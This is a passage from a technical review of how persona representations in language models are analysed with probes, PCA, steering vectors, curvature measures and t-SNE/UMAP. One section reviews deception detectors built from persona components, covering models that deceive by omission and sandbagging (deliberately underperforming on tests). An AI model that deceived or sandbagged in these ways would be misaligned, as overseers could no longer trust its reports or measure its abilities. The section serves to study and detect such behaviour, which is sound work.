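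| Model | Linear probe | Cosine neighbours | Supervised minus PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.160 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.142 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.172 |

In Llama, the neighbour score rose from 0.771 in the full space to 0.909 in the supervised subspace, but fell to 0.749 in the PCA subspace. Cosine similarity therefore works quite well once the irrelevant directions are gone, but keeping the directions of greatest variance is a bad way to remove them. The supervised subspace also held only about 4% of the activations' squared length in Llama. This estimate follows from the fall in that share over the conversation, which was 0.7 percentage points, or about 18% of the share.

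The cause looks more like noise spread across many directions, as in the thousand-direction example, than one huge irrelevant axis, as in the two-dimensional example. When Sun and colleagues removed up to 25 leading components, the neighbour score stayed the same or fell slightly. Centring changed it by less than 0.005, and ordinary distance gave nearly the same scores as cosine similarity.

A control experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled with five levels of sentiment. On these, the supervised subspace brought little or no improvement over the full space. For classifying five emotions in the same persona conversations, it improved the neighbour score by 0.096 in Llama, 0.130 in Qwen and 0.154 in Mistral. Both tasks have five classes, so the number of classes doesn't explain the gap. But the film-review sentences had no system prompt or earlier turns, and there were only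 a ninth as many of them. With about 1,000 persona activations instead of 9,000, Qwen's improvement fell to 0.046, compared with 0.013 for sentiment. The contrast is clearer in Llama and Mistral.

The sentiment result fits a more general link between geometry and decoding. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several standard measures of similarity between two networks can be rewritten as the average agreement between their best linear readouts over many possible tasks. Geometry, on this view, carries information about decoding as an average over tasks, but naming the persona is a single task and may depend on directions that contribute little to that average.

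Sun and colleagues' results only partly met two of the criteria they had set in advance. They expected the neighbour score within the supervised subspace to change by no more than 0.03 over a conversation. It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, while Qwen stayed at 0.643. They also expected the supervised subspace's advantage over the full space to change by at most 0.05 between the first and last turns. In Llama it changed by 0.053, a trivial miss. The fall in neighbour score suggests that personas become harder to tell apart as a conversation goes on, even though the subspace still holds almost the same share of the activations.

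A less noticeable but bigger problem for the supervised subspace is that it did not help consistently on first turns alone. It improved the neighbour score by 0.089 in Llama but made it marginally worse in Qwen and Mistral. Finding the right ten directions takes a good deal of labelled data, and those tests had only about ten training examples per persona, so the subspace was probably hard to estimate.

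Sun and colleagues limit their conclusions to these models and personas and to activations recorded before the answer, and they make no claim about behaviour. Each persona's system prompt was in the context throughout, so a probe could have detected the prompt instead of the persona.

### PCA on averages and on single activations

PCA lost the personas in Sun and colleagues' data, yet Lu and colleagues used it to find their main axes. Both results can hold because Lu and colleagues applied PCA to role vectors, each an average over many answers, while Sun and colleagues applied it to single activations. Let $B$ be the covariance of the true persona means, and $W$ the covariance of single activations around their own persona's mean. If each average covers $n$ independent answers, PCA works on

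$$C_{\text{single}} = B + W, \qquad C_{\text{average}} = B + \frac{W}{n}$$

Suppose the two-coordinate example has many personas, half at −1 and half at 1, and a topic variance of 100. In single activations, the topic's variance is 100 times the persona's. Averaging over more answers shrinks the topic's variance, and PC1 switches from the topic to the persona at 100 answers. With 1,200 answers per average, the topic's variance is only 0.08, and PC1 explains 92% of the total. Asking every role the same questions helps further, because the topic then cancels out.

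PCA on single activations can still find personas if little else varies. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three models short statements that either matched a persona or didn't. For extraversion, one matching statement was "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks". Activations for the two kinds of statement separated along the principal components, most clearly in the last layers. Each statement was about little besides the trait, so little else contributed to the variance. This design also makes it hard to separate the persona from the words that describe it.

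Running PCA on group means can make groups look distinct when they aren't, because averaging by group uses the labels. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, randomly divided 120 samples into three groups with no real differences. They ran PCA on the three group means and plotted the samples on the resulting axes. The groups looked increasingly distinct as the number of variables rose from 12 to 360. Three means always lie in a plane, so the plot includes every accidental difference between them but only two dimensions of the scatter within each group. For $p$ independent variables of variance 1, the expected squared distance between two means of $n$ samples is $2p/n$. With 360 variables and 40 samples per group, this is 18, so the means of identical groups are about 4.2 standard deviations apart.

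Activations have thousands of coordinates, so the same thing could happen when researchers plot single answers on axes computed from role averages. These coordinates are strongly correlated, which reduces the effect, but small groups increase it. In *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, Farnell (2022) simulated three groups with 300 variables, keeping one group at ten samples and increasing the other two to 300. The small group remained an outlier although it came from the same distribution as the others, and weighting the groups by size didn't fix this. Lu and colleagues also required at least ten answers for a role vector.

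This kind of noise can't explain their PC1, because it would not put the roles in nearly the same order in three different models. It is a bigger problem for claims that individual answers form separate clusters. The usual remedy is to project answers that were not used to compute the averages.

This precaution matters even more for supervised subspaces. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* gives an example using face measurements from 100 men and 100 women, with the women split arbitrarily into two groups. Discriminant analysis on 100 principal components completely separated the men from the women, but it also found a strong difference between the two groups of women. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their subspace only to the training conversations.

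### Persona components as deception detectors

Mahadik and Skapars used averaged persona vectors to build deception detectors that work outside their training data. A probe trained on one set of deceptive answers often fails on another because it has learned quirks of the first set, so they projected activations onto the leading components of their persona vectors before training the probe. The deceptive personas, such as "gatekeeper" and "spin doctor", deceive mainly by omission, and the questions are about what to disclose, for example to a colleague taking over a troubled project.

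Across ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, these probes generalised better than probes trained on raw activations. Mahadik and Skapars also compared them with probes on a random direction and on principal components of the dataset. Using a single axis built from the personas for both behaviours (13 harmful and 12 harmless characters) improved generalisation across behaviours as well as datasets.

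A likely reason is that the restricted probe has much less to learn. A probe trained on thousands of coordinates can fit accidental patterns in its training data. Because the persona vectors already fix the direction, a probe trained on one component has to learn only which end counts as deceptive and where to put the threshold.

The evidence is strongest for Llama 3.2 3B, which generated the persona answers. Mahadik and Skapars therefore treat their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama as secondary. An axis built from characters who omit facts may also miss other forms of deception, such as deliberately doing badly on a test.

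In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that last form, known as sandbagging, the hardest to detect. They ran PCA on single activations from role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 100 components. They then looked for a subset of these on which a probe trained on the role-play data would also detect deception in other settings. One method added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled examples of the new kind of deception. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Because it uses those labels, it gives an upper limit on performance, not a practical detector.

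A second method used no examples of the new kind. A language model read the answers at the two ends of each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. Yoo and Skapars then kept the 19 highest-rated components. The table gives the AUC for the two harder tests.

| Test data | All coordinates | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports hiding insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
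| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On both tests, choosing components by variance did far worse than choosing the same number with labels. Choosing those that the original probe weighted most heavily was about as bad as using all coordinates. The 100 components did contain the relevant information, since a probe trained on the new data within them reached at least 0.869. In single activations, neither high variance nor a large probe weight was a good sign that a direction would generalise. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one source of training data, so the numbers may not hold for others.

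### Variance, decodability and use

A direction with little variance can matter as much to a network's output as one with a lot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and linear, the other complicated and nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its final step read both from the same layer in the same way. The simple feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance, but the complicated one explained only about 5%. In a plot of the top components, the points clustered by the simple feature and showed no clear pattern for the other.

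This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. Training the network on the complicated feature first narrowed the gap. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. A persona trait that depends on a complicated condition, such as being honest only when someone might check, could therefore barely show up in PCA and still affect what the model writes.

A probe can also find information that has little effect on the output. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) examines whether models adopt the persona that suits a request for advice. A linear probe applied just before the reply identified the most suitable of three approaches with 65.4% balanced accuracy, but the replies took that approach only 30.8% of the time. The gap was widest when the person needed to be challenged. The probe correctly classified 75% of these cases, but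 the model challenged the person in only 5%. One further round of training raised the share of replies that took the most suitable approach to 44.9%, while the probe's score barely changed. Another produced the highest probe score, 67.8%, but the lowest share of suitable replies, 23.4%.

Much of the probe's success comes from the request itself. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer has processed them, reached 59.9%.

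## Whether the space is flat or curved

Averages, differences and principal components treat persona space as flat. In a flat space, the midpoint between the vectors for a gentle doctor and a combative lawyer should represent a character somewhere between the two. If personas lie on a curved surface, the midpoint can fall off the surface and match no character at all. *PersonaManifold*, the largest study of the question, concludes that the space is curved. Its experiments show that interpolating in a straight line between very different personas works badly, but a flat space with gaps in it could produce much the same results.

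### Two kinds of curvature

Models represent the days of the week in a circle, and steering between days shows how this curvature matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), researchers move the activation from one day towards another while models answer questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving it around the circle takes the answer through the days in order, but moving it in a straight line makes the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, because the line cuts through the circle's empty interior.

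*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with numbers. A model's predictions follow a bell curve, and the researchers shift its centre from 300 towards 700. On a straight path through the activations, the bell curve is much too wide by the time its centre reaches 500, but it keeps roughly its original width on a path that follows the bend in the activations.

"Curved" has two meanings here. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is bent, so a straight line between two points on it can leave the paper. But rolling the sheet doesn't change distances along it, so it has no intrinsic curvature. A sphere has intrinsic curvature because flattening it requires stretching it. Steering along straight lines can fail in both cases. The ring of weekdays, like any one-dimensional curve, has no intrinsic curvature.

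### Adding and scaling persona vectors

The best evidence for flatness comes from *PERSONA*, which uses ten vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the Big Five traits. Adding the "outgoing" vector at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2 gave outgoingness scores of 23, 45, 85 and 98 out of 100. Adding the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8 for those traits, almost the same as adding each alone (88.4 and 45.6). Each vector also made the model slightly more careless, and adding both raised carelessness by 8.4 points, the sum of the separate increases.

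These tests combine traits that one character could easily have, so they would miss curvature that appears only between very different characters. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues theoretically that personas change activations approximately linearly. One of its assumptions is that adding a persona's vector produces a nearly maximal score for that persona. This assumption concerns the end of the path, where the full vector has been added, but curvature would cause problems partway along it.

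*PersonaManifold* cites several failures of vector arithmetic as signs of curvature. One is that trait vectors aren't perpendicular. In *PERSONA*, for example, "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine similarity of 0.75. This isn't evidence of curvature, because vectors in a flat space can meet at any angle.

Some traits also barely respond to steering. "Dependable" starts at 93.5 on a scale that ends at 100, so it has almost no room to rise. "Self-interested" rises only from 7.7 to 20.8, even at double strength. The layers that turn an activation into text are nonlinear, so behaviour can respond unevenly to steering even if the persona vectors lie in a flat space.

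Combining many traits also works less well than adding one. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained copies of a model on different traits and subtracted the original model's weights from each copy to get a vector for each trait. When they added one vector to the original model, its strength had a correlation above 0.9 with the resulting trait score. When they added five at once, the average correlation was about 0.58. They attribute the drop to overlap between the vectors, and randomly deleting part of each one raised the correlation to 0.65. However, they varied single vectors up to a strength of 2 but combined ones only up to 0.4, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation by itself. These are also vectors of weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about activations.

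Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested addition most systematically. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, they added all 171 pairs of 19 trait vectors in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, each trait scored more than 20 points below what its vector produced alone. All 40 were pairs of traits that the model doesn't strongly show by default.

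Additive steering has limits, but this result doesn't show that curvature causes them. Zeng and colleagues used both vectors at maximum strength, so the combined push was often larger than any they had tried with one vector. They did not compare it with random vectors of the same length. Some pairs, such as "optimistic" and "somber", would be hard to combine in any geometry. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a further problem with steering at several layers. The first vector changes the activations that later layers receive, and the later vectors may not suit the changed activations.

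### Measuring distance along a surface

*PersonaManifold* tests for curvature more directly, using its vectors for about 2,000 personas in each of three models. It approximates a path along the surface with a series of steps between nearby personas.

Suppose seven personas sit 30° apart on a half circle of radius 1. The straight line between the two end personas has length 2, and its midpoint is the centre of the circle, 1 unit from every persona. A path between the same two personas that moves only from neighbour to neighbour takes six hops of about 0.52 each, or 3.1 in total, which is 1.55 times the straight-line distance.

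The method also rescales the hops. Around each persona $x_i$, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$, about 100 of them, and computes their covariance around $x_i$:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in \mathcal{N}_i} (x_j - x_i)(x_j - x_i)^\top$$

Let $v_a$ and $\lambda_a$ be the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $C_i$, up to the estimated intrinsic dimension $m$. The length of a hop $\Delta = x_j - x_i$, measured from $x_i$, is then

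$$\|\Delta\|_i = \sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{m} \frac{(\Delta \cdot v_a)^2}{\lambda_a + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A hop counts for more in directions along which nearby personas vary little. For example, a hop of 2 units counts as 1 if the neighbours typically vary by 2 in that direction, and as 4 if they vary by 0.5. Each link's length is the average of the values from its two ends. The length of the shortest path through the links is the geodesic distance, $d_g$.

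To measure intrinsic curvature, *PersonaManifold* uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two personas:

$$\mathrm{Ric}(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{d_g(x_i, x_j)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ gives equal weight to each neighbour of $x_i$. $W_1$ is the average distance that one persona's neighbours would have to move to take the places of the other's, with the most efficient matching. In a flat, evenly filled space, this equals the distance between the two personas, so the curvature is 0. The curvature is positive if the neighbours move less than that, as on a sphere, and negative if they move more, as on a saddle. For example, if two personas are 10 units apart and their neighbours have to move 8 on average, the curvature is 0.2. Professions such as teacher and engineer tended to have positive curvature, and fictional characters tended to have negative curvature.

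### Predicting which personas behave alike

A more useful distance should predict which personas behave similarly. *PersonaManifold* tests this with 150 questions about situations such as someone cutting in line. Each of 10,000 test items has an anchor persona, a second persona that answers much like it, and a third whose answers are at least three times as far from the anchor's. A distance passes an item if it places the second persona closer to the anchor than the third, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

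| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line with rescaled directions | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Neighbour graph without rescaling | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Neighbour graph with local rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The full method improves on straight lines by 5 to 6 percentage points. The gain is nearly as large on multiple-choice questions alone, so the gain doesn't depend on how the researchers compared written answers. Even the best distance is wrong on almost a third of these comparisons, although the two candidates behave very differently. Human raters agreed with the intended answer on 86% of a sample.

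Rescaling directions by their overall spread, which gives the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for 2.2 of the 6.1 points gained in Llama. This part of the gain does not come from curvature, because rescaling a flat space leaves it flat. Following the graph without rescaling adds 1.7 points.

Isomap does better than the unscaled graph, but this isn't clear evidence for curvature either. Isomap normally measures path lengths in an unscaled graph, then lays the points out in a flat space so that straight-line distances approximate those lengths. If Isomap and the unscaled graph method used the same graph, flattening it improved the predictions. *PersonaManifold* attributes the difference between Mahalanobis and Isomap to the graph, but Isomap also removes the rescaling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. UMAP, another baseline, did about as well as Mahalanobis.

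The improvement in Llama was 11.7 points for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, but only 1.4 points for the quarter with the lowest. *PersonaManifold* takes this as a sign that curvature matters most where the surface bends most. However, two distances that are nearly proportional rank personas in nearly the same order, so any difference in accuracy would tend to appear where the distances disagree, whether or not curvature caused the disagreement.

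### Steering between distant personas

The steering results are stronger evidence against relying on straight lines. For each pair of personas, the researchers smoothed the shortest path through the graph, picked ten points along it, and steered the model with the vector at each point. Coherence is the average similarity between the model's replies at one point. Smoothness is the share of steps on which the Big Five scores move towards the target persona. These are the results for Llama:

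| Pairs and path | Coherence | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio, straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| High ratio, circular arc | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| High ratio, unsmoothed graph path | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| High ratio, smoothed graph path | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Low ratio, straight line | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Low ratio, smoothed graph path | 0.70 | 0.67 |

At the midpoint between high-ratio personas, coherence averaged 0.43 on the straight line and 0.66 on the smoothed, curved path. In one example, the personas are a pediatrician who avoids conflict and a confrontational trial lawyer, and the model responds to a colleague who criticises its work in a meeting. Halfway along the straight line, it both welcomes the criticism and strongly rejects it, while halfway along the curved path it calmly accepts the valid points and asks for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

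Three human raters also found the curved path more natural, with average scores of 3.91 against 3.18 out of 5 on high-ratio pairs. On low-ratio pairs, the scores were 3.72 and 3.65.

A third metric, manifold adherence, rose from 0.41 to 0.62 on high-ratio pairs in Llama, but it is partly circular. It uses the method's own geodesic distance to measure how close each point is to an observed persona, and the method builds its path from observed personas. Coherence, smoothness and the human ratings don't have this problem.

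The coherence gains may still have an explanation other than curvature. The unsmoothed path, which moves from one observed persona to the next, achieves about two thirds of the gain in Llama and all of it in Mistral. Each stop on this path is the vector of a character the model has played, so it is not surprising that replies are coherent there. The same could happen in a flat space with gaps between personas. A simple test would be to find the observed persona nearest the midpoint of the straight line and steer with its vector. If this worked as well as the graph path, the path's shape would not matter much.

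### Whether flat data could look curved

Two thousand personas are very few for measuring curvature in about 20 dimensions. Even two positions along each dimension would make 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that local neighbourhoods are hard to define in high dimensions without enormous amounts of data.

Sparse data can make a flat space look curved. Suppose 2,000 points are drawn from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction of a flat 20-dimensional space, and each is linked to its 100 nearest neighbours. Two typical points aren't linked, and there is rarely a third point close to the line between them, so the shortest path along the links takes a detour. By a rough calculation, that path is about 1.4 times as long as the straight line, even without rescaling. In *PersonaManifold*, the most common ratios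 of path length to straight-line distance are around 1.15 to 1.25, but about 60% of pairs exceed 1.2 and a quarter exceed 1.5. Real personas don't follow this simple distribution, but the example shows that ratios well above 1 are possible without curvature.

Even in a flat space, a straight line between two personas will often cross a sparsely populated region. In the same cloud, the midpoint between two typical points is about 71% as far from the centre as they are, and only 3% of the points lie that close to the centre.

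The ratio also compares two distances that use different units. The rescaled hops are measured in multiples of the local spread, while straight lines are measured in the activations' own units. Doubling every activation would leave the geodesic distance almost unchanged and halve the ratio, without changing the shape of the data. A ratio of 1 can therefore indicate flatness only if the researchers first put both distances on the same scale, which the published method does not do.

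More data would not fix every bias of neighbour graphs. *On the Estimation of Latent Distances Using Graph Distances* (2018) shows that when data is flat and every link counts equally, no single scale factor makes the graph's path lengths match the straight-line distances. This mismatch comes from the data's boundary and persists however large the sample. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) shows that the distance a graph approaches also depends on the link weights. With *PersonaManifold*'s weights, a hop of a given size adds less to the path length where personas are more spread out, so the shortest path can bend towards sparse regions of a flat space.

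Curvature is harder to estimate than distance. *Ollivier-Ricci curvature convergence in random geometric graphs* (van der Hoorn, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) proved that Ollivier curvature approaches the true Ricci curvature as data increase, but only with a modified definition that uses neighbourhoods of intermediate size. *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds* (2023) adds that the graph must approximate distances along the surface very accurately. A set of 2,000 personas probably does not meet these conditions. If personas form clusters, two members of the same cluster share many neighbours, which by itself makes the measured curvature positive.

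Two other studies that report curvature have similar problems. Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it, then divided path lengths after reconstruction by straight-line distances between codes. The ratios were well above 1 for activations related to four behaviours, including power-seeking. But a reconstruction that tripled all lengths would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space. Their metric also adds length where the networks disagree, which tends to happen where data are sparse. Their curved steering method outperformed straight-line steering, which shows that straight-line steering can be improved on but does not establish that the space is curved.

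*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* examines 21 personas in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring how easily a random walk through the activations gets from one to another. Among pairs of personas about equally far apart in a straight line, the walk moved more easily between two of the same broad type, such as two assistant-like personas. The essay concludes that the space isn't flat, though it notes that some of its patterns could be artifacts of using so few personas. But two separate clusters in a flat space would give the same result, because a random walk rarely crosses the gap between them.

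*PersonaManifold* includes one check against a false finding of curvature. The researchers divided the personas into five groups by local density and compared types of persona within each group. Professional and fictional personas still differed in curvature, and density had almost no correlation with curvature (0.08 in Llama), so density alone doesn't explain the difference. But the check doesn't rule out flat clusters, because two equally dense neighbourhoods can differ in shape or in how much they overlap with others.

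The researchers also tested their distance estimates on two artificial surfaces, a sphere and a "Swiss roll" (a flat sheet rolled into a spiral). The estimates correlated with the true distances at 0.86 to 0.94, which shows that the method can recover distances along a bent two-dimensional surface from 5,000 points. The Swiss roll has no intrinsic curvature, so it could have served as a check on the curvature measure, but the researchers report only distances and dimension for it.

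The study did not include a flat control with the same covariance as the personas. Such a control would draw 2,000 random points from a normal distribution with that covariance and put them through the same steps. A stricter version would give professional, demographic and fictional personas separate averages and covariances, to reproduce any clusters. Both controls would be quick to run, since the geometry calculations take only about 15 minutes per model. If the real personas had much higher ratios or more varied curvature than either control, the case for a curved space would be considerably stronger.

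## How t-SNE and UMAP draw high-dimensional points on a plane

Researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP to plot personas on a plane. Both methods start from a rough layout of the points and adjust it step by step until neighbours on the plane roughly match neighbours in the original high-dimensional data. PCA instead uses a fixed formula to compute each point's position from its original coordinates. t-SNE and UMAP show groups well, but they discard most of the information about how distinct the groups are.

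### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. The first step turns the distances between the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into probabilities. Seen from point $i$, the probability of point $j$ being its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

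The numerator is a weight that falls with distance along a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width $\sigma_i$. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities for each $i$ add up to 1. Points more than a few widths away get very little weight. With a width of 1, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.011 at a distance of 3, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at a distance of 10.

The width differs from point to point. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and for each point the software searches for the width that satisfies

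$$\exp\left(-\sum_{j \neq i} p_{j|i} \ln p_{j|i}\right) = \text{perplexity}$$

If a point's probability were split equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be exactly 30, so perplexity works as a smoothed count of neighbours. Points in crowded regions get a narrow Gaussian and isolated points get a wide one. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested a perplexity between 5 and 50. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue that it should roughly match the expected cluster size, which is hard to estimate when the plot is meant to show whether clusters exist at all.

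Finally, the two directions are averaged into one probability per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

### Placing the points

Each data point also has a position $y_i$ on the plane. These positions have neighbour probabilities of their own, computed from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} v_{kl}}, \qquad v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

This curve, a Student's t-distribution, has a heavier tail than the Gaussian, so it falls more slowly at large distances. A plane can hold only three points that are all equally far from one another, while $d$ dimensions can hold $d + 1$, so points that are moderately far apart in the data would end up crowded together in the plot. The heavy tail lets them spread out, which exaggerates some gaps by design. For example, the Gaussian weight of 0.011 at a distance of 3 corresponds to a distance of 9.4 on the heavy-tailed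 curve, while the weight of 0.61 at a distance of 1 corresponds to 0.8. If the plot matched both weights exactly, a distance that was three times another in the data would become almost twelve times as large in the plot.

The mismatch between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term is multiplied by $p_{ij}$, so drawing two close neighbours far apart costs a lot, but drawing two unrelated points side by side costs little. The software reduces the total by gradient descent, moving every point a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. The gradient for point $i$ is

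$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_{j \neq i} (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \, \frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

Each step moves the points against this gradient. Two points move closer together if they are less likely to be neighbours on the plane than in the data, and further apart if they are more likely to be.

### Early exaggeration, starting positions and seeds

In the first phase of the descent, early exaggeration strengthens the attraction by multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) reports that the original version used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and the widely used later software a factor of 12 for 250 steps. Points that belong together contract into tight clumps, which can move past one another easily. The factor then returns to 1 and the clumps expand.

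The descent can end in many different layouts, depending on where the points start. Traditionally, they start at random positions set by a number called the seed, so changing the seed can change the picture. They can also start at positions given by the first two principal components.

Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran t-SNE on 2,000 points on a straight line in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 5, it twisted the line and broke it into many pieces, in different places for different starts. A PCA start preserved the line better than a random one, but its final loss was slightly worse, at −5.476 compared with −5.482 (lower is better, and a constant has been left out). Projecting the line onto the plane, which distorts nothing, had a much worse loss of −1.123, so a lower loss does not mean a more accurate picture. They also plotted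 a square grid of 400 points from nine random starts at a perplexity of 4, and two of the plots split the grid into two well-separated pieces. These perplexities are at or below the bottom of the usual range, which makes breaks more likely because each point has so few neighbours holding it in place.

Linderman and Steinerberger saw similar tangles and traced them to the random start. The line tangles as it contracts, and the later steps can't untangle it. When they used a much larger exaggeration factor, proportional to the number of points, and a smaller step size, the points along the contracted line ended up in the right order.

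### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, also match neighbours in the data to neighbours on a plane, but they start from a graph that links each point only to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The weight of the link from $i$ to $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, even if it is far away. The width $\sigma_i$ makes the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$.

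UMAP also uses a different cost function, a cross-entropy that directly penalises unlinked points that lie close together as well as linked points that lie far apart. To save time, the software computes the repulsion from only a random sample of points. It usually starts from a spectral layout, computed from the eigenvectors of the graph. Besides $k$, the user sets a minimum distance that controls how tightly points can pack. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as mainly a matter of appearance.

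UMAP has a reputation for preserving more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) chose it for that reason when they plotted activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. UMAP was also more stable in a separate test on measurements of a million cells, where its plot of a 5% sample matched its full plot more closely than t-SNE's sample plots matched theirs at any sample size. Part of UMAP's advantage may come from the starting layout, since a spectral start, unlike a random one, already contains some large-scale structure.

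McInnes and colleagues say UMAP may not be the best choice if global structure is the main interest, and they warn that it can find structure in noise. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, and all three of Lu and colleagues' sets of role vectors are smaller than that.

### What the plots keep and what they lose

t-SNE and UMAP mostly keep near neighbours together, but no method can do this for every data set. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that if many points are scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, any map onto a bounded part of the plane puts almost every point right beside one that wasn't close to it on the sphere.

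Distances between clusters are much less reliable. Suppose two tight groups are 10 units apart and the Gaussian width is 1. The weights across the gap are around $10^{-22}$, so the probabilities would be almost the same if the groups were 100 units apart. The gap in the plot depends on the repulsion between points and their starting positions, and only very weakly on the gap in the data.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is also a poor guide to how spread out its points were in the original space. If one group becomes ten times as wide but is still far from the others, the widths of its Gaussians also grow tenfold, and its probabilities don't change. A group of nearly identical personas and a loose collection of varied ones can therefore look equally compact, which hides their difference in density. UMAP also rescales distances around each point. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection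 (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a version called DensMAP that is designed to preserve density.

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning, because the loss depends only on the distances between plotted points and doesn't change when the whole plot is rotated or reflected. A persona at the far left of a t-SNE plot isn't necessarily extreme in any respect, whereas one at the end of PC1 has an extreme projection onto that direction in activation space.

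### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Several theorems give conditions under which t-SNE finds real clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during the early exaggeration phase, each well-separated cluster shrinks exponentially to a small ball. With exaggeration factor $\alpha$, step size $h$ and $n$ points, each step multiplies a cluster's diameter by roughly $1 - \alpha h/n$. For 10,000 points and the standard settings $\alpha = 12$ and $h = 200$, this multiplier is 0.76, so ten steps reduce the diameter to about 6% of its original size. They also showed that this phase closely resembles spectral clustering, an older method that groups points using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix.

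Shrinking isn't enough, because two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. Arora and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, they stay apart. Each cluster $\ell$ needs a typical squared distance $b_\ell$ and the whole data set a constant $\gamma$ such that:

- any two points in the cluster have a squared distance of at least $b_\ell/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of the cluster within $b_\ell$;
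- any two points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $1 + \gamma \ln n$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.

With 1,000 points and $\gamma = 0.1$, squared distances between points in different clusters must be at least 1.69 times the typical squared distance within a cluster. The theorem then guarantees, with 99% probability, a plot in which every point is at least twice as close to its own cluster as to any point outside it.

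For round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the required separation between centres is only about $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while each point is about $d^{1/2}$ from its own centre. In 4,096 dimensions, these distances are 8 and 64. t-SNE can still miss differences that a linear probe would find. In the earlier example with noise in 1,000 directions, a probe could distinguish two personas whose centres were only 2 units apart, well below $1{,}000^{1/4}$, or about 5.6.

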